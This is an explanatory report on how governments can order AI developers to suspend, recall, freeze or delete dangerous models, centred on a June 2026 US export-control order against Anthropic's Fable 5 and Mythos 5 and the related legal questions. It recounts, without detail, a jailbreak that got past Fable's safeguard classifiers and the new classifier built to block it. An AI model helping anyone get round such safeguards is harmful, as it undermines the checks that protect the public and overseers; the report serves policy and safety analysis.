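# What governments can order developers to stop doing when an AI model is found dangerous

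## Models, weights and the kinds of order a government can give

A stop order is a binding government order requiring the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to stop some use or transfer of it. Governments issue stop orders when they judge that a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and that the developer's precautions are too weak. In June 2026, one such order took two models offline for every customer of their American developer, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained the same day.

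Government orders can be narrow or broad. A government might close an app while the model keeps running at a cloud company, or forbid new copies without affecting any existing users. Predicting what an order would achieve requires knowing what a model physically is and who has it.

### What a model is and where it runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses roughly that definition. A law needs a more precise one, which legislators usually base on computing power, cost or revenue. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would initially cover systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

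An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce them, but they are stored in files that are easy to copy. Running the trained model to produce an output is called inference. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

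Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a server that runs the model and returns the answers. They never hold the weights. The server's operator can refuse a customer, filter requests or switch the model off.

The operator is not always the developer. Developers also sell through cloud companies, and the arrangements differ even for Anthropic's Claude models. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon staff own and run, and the provider has no access to them, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs the inference itself, as it announced in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Amazon's customers can now choose between Bedrock and a new service, the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes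 Bedrock as the service "where AWS is the data processor", but that is a privacy-law term and does not settle who can turn the model off. Amazon's statement that providers cannot enter the Bedrock accounts is better evidence of who can.

Some customers, mainly governments and regulated businesses, want to run the model in their own buildings. Google has sold its Gemini models this way since August 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported the general release of an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks. Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, described it as "a fully disconnected deployment" on hardware that Google supplies. Google Cloud's product page, *Google Distributed Cloud*, confirms that it needs no external connection. Such an installation may therefore have no remote off switch.

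Developers also use their own models for research, coding and operations. This internal deployment can begin before any customer has access to a model and continue after customers lose access. An order can cover internal use if it is worded to do so. The June 2026 directive, for example, covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

Finally, anyone can download open-weight models. Websites that host the files can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misusers. But removing the files doesn't affect copies that people have already saved, and the developer cannot force a fix on those copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can monitor them centrally, and that users can trivially disable any safety tool that sits outside the model. Most stop orders therefore make sense only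 for models whose weights the developer has kept within a small group.

### The kinds of order

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list of what a developer could do after a release went wrong, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. They wrote it for companies that control access to their models through an interface, and considered most of it unenforceable for downloadable models. A government deciding what to order needs many of the same distinctions, plus others about copies of the model.

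A release block is the earliest of these orders. It forbids the developer from offering a model that the public does not yet have, so customers lose nothing they already use.

Once customers have the model, the choice is between suspension, withdrawal and recall. A suspension temporarily halts access or use, and the government can lift it. A withdrawal ends further supply to the market. A recall disables or retrieves the copies or access that users already have. EU law treats withdrawal and recall as separate measures. The difference is clear for ordinary goods, since a shop stops selling a withdrawn toy, while parents return a recalled one. It is much less clear for a hosted model, because the customer has nothing to return and every answer is arguably a new supply. A withdrawal order for a hosted model should therefore state whether existing accounts close. The terms are also used loosely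 in practice. Anthropic described the June directive as an order to "suspend" access, but objected to "recalling a commercial model".

A capability restriction leaves the model in service but removes one use of it. O'Brien and colleagues list tools for doing this, including filters on outputs, limits on the other software a model may operate, and an end to fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a customer's task). This order disrupts customers the least, but its effectiveness depends on the safeguard used. O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. Someone who stole the model's weights could therefore bring that ability back.

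Two orders address that danger without restricting use of the model. A weight freeze bans copying or sending the weights to any new place or person. A duty to secure weights requires the developer to protect existing copies from its own staff as well as outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers, and predicted that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would take years. So although a government can impose a security duty in a day, no developer could meet the highest standard that quickly.

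Deletion means destroying the copies of the model's weights. It is the only order on the list that nobody can reverse, and it removes evidence that investigators may want. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and telemetry (the technical records of how the system ran).

A halt to training or research concerns models that do not exist yet. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as the finished model and the derivatives they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes the bill in *The Law of Stop*, which surveys forty laws, standards and company policies for powers and duties to stop AI.

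### One model in four places

Suppose a company called Larch sells a model called Heron. People use Heron through Larch's app, which runs on Larch's servers. Cloud provider A keeps a copy in accounts that Larch cannot enter (the Bedrock arrangement). Larch itself runs Heron on cloud provider B's machines (the Microsoft arrangement). An electricity company runs a copy in its own data centre, with no outside connection. Larch's engineers also use Heron to write code, and Larch is training a successor. The government now sends an order only to Larch.

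| Order | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Release block (before launch) | All four customer uses, before they begin | Larch's internal use; training of the successor |
| Suspension of customer access | The app and cloud B; cloud A once its staff act | The electricity company's copy, until someone there switches it off; internal use |
| Withdrawal | Sales to new customers | The electricity company's copy; existing accounts, unless the order closes them |
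| Recall | Existing accounts; the electricity company's copy, once someone disables or returns it | Internal use; the files on Larch's servers |
| Restriction of one capability, such as finding software flaws | That use, wherever the operator installs the filter | Every other use; the restricted use too at the electricity company, until an update arrives by hand |
| Weight freeze | Delivery to a third cloud or a second private customer | All present use |
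| Duty to secure weights | No use; it makes theft harder | All present use |
| Deletion | All use of every copy destroyed, permanently | Any copy that the order misses; Larch's knowledge of how to train another |
| Halt to training and research | The successor; experiments on Heron | All four customer uses |

Larch can close its app and its service on cloud B without asking anyone. At cloud A it needs the cloud company to act, so a careful government would name that company in the order as well. Stopping use at the electricity company is harder still, because somebody has to go to the machines, and a government that wanted proof would have to send its own inspector or trust the electricity company's word.

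A weight freeze also needs more careful drafting than the table suggests. Google Cloud, which resells Claude, says its platform handles automatic scaling and failover. Both can involve loading a model onto more machines. If each new machine counted as a new place, a freeze would cap the number of customers Heron could serve and might take Heron offline when a server failed.

Heron may already be running as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps through other software. Perez lists six points where such a system could be halted: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but those it has already issued may still go through. A payment that Heron ordered at noon could therefore clear after the model had been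 shut down everywhere.

None of the nine orders does everything, so a government may need to combine several. Suppose it wanted to stop all use of Heron and prevent new copies, but keep the model intact rather than delete it, for study and possible return to use. It would need a suspension that expressly covered internal use and the private installation, a weight freeze, and a duty to secure the weights.

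### Orders, requests and pledges

An order is binding when it rests on a legal power and the developer faces a penalty for ignoring it. Anthropic disputed the June directive but complied the day it arrived. A voluntary request has no such legal power. Later that month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. Perez reports that OpenAI did so under protest, and that the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. The delay looked like a release block to customers, but OpenAI could legally have refused. Refusing would have been risky, though, because the government had acted against a competitor two weeks earlier.

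A company's own pledge to pause is an even weaker public safeguard, because the company sets the conditions for pausing, judges whether they have been met and can revise the pledge. Companies sometimes withdraw models voluntarily. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either by then.

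Developers' current pledges mostly concern models that are not yet on sale. Google DeepMind's framework, as Perez reads it, provides for withholding a model before deployment but not for stopping one already running. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of its framework's three scenarios about what competitors are doing. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities that did not meet tightened security controls and moved Astra into isolated test environments, but continued developing the model. Perhaps OpenAI never meant "cannot rule out" to trigger the full halt, but no outsider could compel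 it to settle the question.

As of December 2026, the United States has no statute for stopping a dangerous model. The June directive was an export-control measure. Executive Order 14,409, signed a week earlier, provides for voluntary early government access to new models but disclaims any power to require a licence. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but Perez notes that neither state's law lets an official interrupt a model. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found kill-switch legislation still in committee as members prepared for the new Congress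 in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. The European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. China, South Korea and Vietnam also have binding stop provisions, but these apply to AI services or systems. Of the forty instruments Perez examined, seven contained a binding requirement of any kind, and only the EU's covered the general-purpose model itself.

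## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Within five hours, Anthropic had shut both down for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened one safeguard and made several commitments to the government.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

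Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but they had different safeguards and users. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

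The main difference in safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block requests or answers that look dangerous. AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as the same model without them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch, so that a request that got slightly past them would still be harmless. Anthropic also kept Fable users' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, which was a change for some businesses. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offered Fable, told customers that it offered its other Claude models with no data retention, and left Fable off for companies until an administrator accepted the new terms.

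The government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic had worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. The executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June did not require Anthropic to get approval.

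### From a phone call to a shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to bypass its safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

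Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the bypass and removing the models. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running.

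Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. In the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg (2026) obtained, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. It was based on export-control law, which Commerce had never before applied to the use of a hosted model.

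The shutdown took most of the evening. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud business posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, which had been on sale for less than four days.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required a licence for access by foreigners, and he counted access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so, saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

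Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but a rule about location is much easier to apply than one about citizenship. A French engineer in Boston and her American colleague may share an office network and a company account. Even checking passports would not have been enough. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States and includes organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status and where each customer was incorporated.

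Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but Lutnick required "individually-validated" ones, which officials consider one at a time, and Anthropic had deployed Fable to what it called hundreds of millions of people. Because the order gave no notice, Anthropic could not safely keep any users. With several weeks' notice it might have kept some American business customers, since employers know who on their staff may lawfully work in the country.

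Anthropic's own foreign staff lost models that they may have helped to build, and Axios reported that the company felt the effect at once.

Officials had demanded by telephone at 1 p.m. that both models be taken off the market. By that night, a licensing rule had removed them, even though it did not formally restrict American users.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Lutnick did not explain what those users might do with them. According to Anthropic, he also did not describe the bypass in any detail.

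Anonymous officials gave other reasons. One told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) was the first report of the letter, that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

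Accounts of that Friday conflict. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

These reasons called for different remedies. If the bypass was the problem, Anthropic could fix it. If the models might reach foreign spies, the government needed to know who the customers were. If the government's own computers were not ready, Anthropic could not fix that, and everyone had to wait until they were.

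The worry about foreign spies predated the order. In April, Anthropic introduced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to some 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's report probably triggered the order without being its only cause. However, an Anthropic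 spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company (Fortune, 2026).

Within hours, Anthropic responded that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

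On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company said it had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight had completed it. This is good evidence that other models could have produced the reported outputs, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have got out of Fable by building on the same bypass.

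Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to the law firm Steptoe. Some critics also saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

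*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) included less sympathetic remarks from the first night by the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a weapon. Anthropic had indeed spent two months telling the public that Mythos's abilities were too dangerous for general release, and Fable used the same underlying model.

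### What customers and resellers lost

The order went only to Anthropic, but other companies had to help carry it out. Amazon's staff run Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to end access there. Amazon did so the same evening, and its public notice mentioned revoking access but not removing any copies of the model.

GitHub suspended Fable in every Copilot product on 12 June and apologised for the disruption. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many companies' models, also suspended Fable for all its users. It told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

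Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its strongest model outside the Mythos class, so most customers could switch to a weaker model on the same service. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable in four days, so this was a mild test of the effects of a sudden shutdown. An order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

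The order was addressed to Anthropic, but some of the work of complying fell to companies that had built Fable into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to disable or reroute any connection that could still call the suspended models, and to keep records of when access stopped and what replaced it. It also suggested checking whether suppliers might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped them.

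Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they had more to lose because they were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Allied governments and foreign companies were in the weakest position. They had no say in the decision, and European officials complained about their new dependence on Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

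### The return, in two stages

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but by Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal to restore both models.

The first release came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Semafor reported that there were more than 100, all American, including government agencies and major companies. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, which removed the nationality problem for a small set of vetted institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

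He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On a literal reading, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted classifiers.

Fable's return depended on the classifiers. Anthropic trained a new one, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes it to Opus 4.8. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

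The fix, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Vercel's Zheng (2026) told developers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model was the same one they had used in June, and advised them to set up a fallback for blocked requests. The order, which had stopped all use of Fable, therefore ended with a somewhat tighter restriction on one kind of use.

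On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's commitments to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting on the letter for Reuters, quote Lutnick reserving the right to reconsider "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic presented these commitments as voluntary cooperation, but it could now be penalized for breaking them.

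Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test both. It also promised to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

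Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic first restored access through its own apps and developer platform, and promised to restore it on cloud services "as quickly as possible". The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod had the model working on Amazon Bedrock the same day, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Mythos 5 did not return as fully. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that both models were available again to their respective users. But Anthropic said in its own announcement that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Anthropic was waiting for the government's agreement even though these partners' access no longer required a licence.

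### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

By then the government had already intervened over the next model of similar power, this time before its release. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke to Lutnick that day, and the source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

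The comparison with Mythos was fair on at least one measure. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the company's highest risk threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself.

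OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for its American users. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration was approving customers case by case, a stronger form of control than OpenAI described. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, arguing that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

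CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the public launch on 7 July and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was shorter than the time Fable was unavailable, and nobody lost access to a model they were already using.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases belonged entirely to the companies. This accurately described the June executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish, two weeks earlier, to be sure that the government had approved the model.

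## What the United States can order under existing law

An American official who wants to stop a dangerous AI model has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls in June 2026, and Anthropic complied with a shutdown the same evening. Its compliance is weak evidence that Lutnick had the legal power to act, because a company may obey an order that a court would strike down, especially if it could be prosecuted for refusing.

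### The two grounds for the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence to send one to a given country. An is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, is quicker because it takes effect at once, but it binds only the company that receives it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a wider rule.

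The law Lutnick used has been public since 16 June, when Bloomberg published his letter, as Harvard Law Review records. The law firm Mayer Brown lists the two provisions he cited. Just Security inferred the law from press reports because the government had disclosed nothing, and Rozenshtein (2026) also had to guess in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written on 15 June. In October, Perez still mistakenly called the legal basis unstated, but is right that the government has not disclosed the specific finding behind the order.

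The first provision is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used it before, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The section allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (2024 text, reproduced by FindLaw), which is what an is-informed letter does. But it applies only to technology that a group of agencies has already identified through a process that includes public notice and comment.

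Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and on what basis he could bypass it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because an is-informed letter does not need the formal approval of other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Even if that is true of is-informed letters in general, it does not explain how Fable and Mythos became an identified technology under section 4817. The first ground looks defective unless some earlier process had identified them or models like them.

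The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence and has no such identification step. Lutnick could still use either provision only if the model was something the regulations control and letting a foreigner use it was an export.

### Is a model a controlled item?

Weights are the easiest part of a model to control, and Rozenshtein considers them the part that best fits export law. A January 2025 rule explicitly covered them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Act and the regulations stayed in force.

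Lutnick required a licence to export the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not just their weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers say that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. A model does not fit easily within the legal definition. The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item. A drawing of a missile guidance system is technology because an engineer needs it to build the system. Lutnick did not name any item that people need Fable to develop, produce or use.

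Rozenshtein suggests that Fable's answers could be technology even if the model is not. If Fable wrote instructions for a cyberattack, for example, those instructions might be information necessary for using a controlled hacking tool. This argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but it gives much less support to banning Fable entirely, since most of its answers are no help in an attack. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce could justify a blanket ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not refer to individual outputs.

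Commerce could classify the model as software instead. That would satisfy section 744.22(b), which covers any item subject to the regulations, but not section 4817, which covers only technology. It would also weaken the case for restricting foreigners inside the United States. The rule that applies to them covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, which computers execute. A file of weights looks more like object code.

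Harvard Law Review also raises an exemption for software that is already in wide circulation. The exemption seems a poor fit for Fable, because Anthropic never released the model's weights, but it would be a much better defence for the developer of an open-weight model.

Commerce could remove some of this doubt by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS place frontier models in a holding category called 0Y521 once it settles on technical parameters. Developers could then check whether their models were covered, which they could not do from a private letter to Anthropic.

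### Is remote use an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats a shipment or transmission out of the country as an export. It also covers "deemed exports", in which releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

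People who use Fable through hosted access receive its answers but not its weights. For years the government treated similar arrangements as outside its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that providing computing power over the internet was a service, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about the user's nationality. If Commerce had applied that advice to Fable, Anthropic would not have needed to sort its users by nationality and would have had no reason to shut out Americans.

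Two later opinions followed the same approach. In 2011 the bureau advised that a foreign engineer could maintain a cloud company's servers without causing a deemed export of the customers' data, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Showing the engineer other controlled technology could still require a licence. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the bureau found no export of software when customers run a program on an American server without downloading it, even if the program is restricted encryption software and the customer is a foreign government.

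Commerce has some room to argue that these opinions don't apply to a dangerous AI model. Each answered one company's question, and the 2009 opinion ends with a warning that different facts may lead to different duties. None concerned a program that could find flaws in other people's software and write code to exploit them. In 2014 the bureau also wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", which would fit Rozenshtein's argument about dangerous answers.

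According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably also rely on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument would be that enough answers amount to a release of the model. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The bureau has also written that potential access to technology is not a release. This seems a good answer to a ban on every user, but perhaps a weaker one to a ban on a customer whom Anthropic has caught copying the model on a large scale.

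In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown treats it as evidence that BIS lacks the power to regulate such use today. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a vote in one chamber in 2026 does not determine what an Act from 2018 means. The bill also applies only to items that the regulations already cover, so Commerce would still have to establish that a model is one of them.

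The Commerce Department has kept to its legal theory. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for listed American institutions on 26 June, he again referred to "deemed exports and reexports", in a passage that Semafor quoted.

Commerce's power over Larch, the imaginary company that makes Heron, depends heavily on the form of access. Commerce could very probably stop Larch from sending Heron's weights to a data centre in Ireland, or from giving a copy to a French engineer in Boston. Rozenshtein warns that the second ban might exclude the researchers best able to fix the model. It is doubtful whether Commerce could stop a French customer in Paris from putting questions to Heron. Its case is weaker still if she asks the same questions on a trip to Boston, because nothing has left the country and only the deemed-export rule could apply. Export law does not cover an American customer in Ohio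 at all, nor Larch's American engineers, who could go on using Heron to build its successor.

One narrower power does not depend on an export. In its 2009 opinion the bureau noted that a company may need a licence for a service that it knows will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Because the company must know this, the power can help block service to an identified customer, but not to hundreds of millions of users the company does not know.

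### Can a rule about military intelligence reach every foreigner?

Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section.

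The best argument for a worldwide rule is that a risk of diversion exists even where the customer's country is friendly. A GRU officer who wants Fable, for example, may use a front company in Cyprus to hide his identity. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any powerful product sold online, and the list of countries would no longer limit anything. The phrase "specific exports" also fits poorly with a rule that covers every transfer to every foreigner. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the section this way.

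A letter covering named customers, or everyone in China and Russia, would have had a much stronger legal basis. But it would have achieved less, because Anthropic already barred use from China and a front company could have kept its account.

Officials also review every application under this section with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick set out how Anthropic should apply. If he meant the section's ordinary policy to govern those applications, the licence requirement was closer to a ban than its name suggests, because even a Canadian hospital with no military-intelligence use to describe would have faced a presumption of denial.

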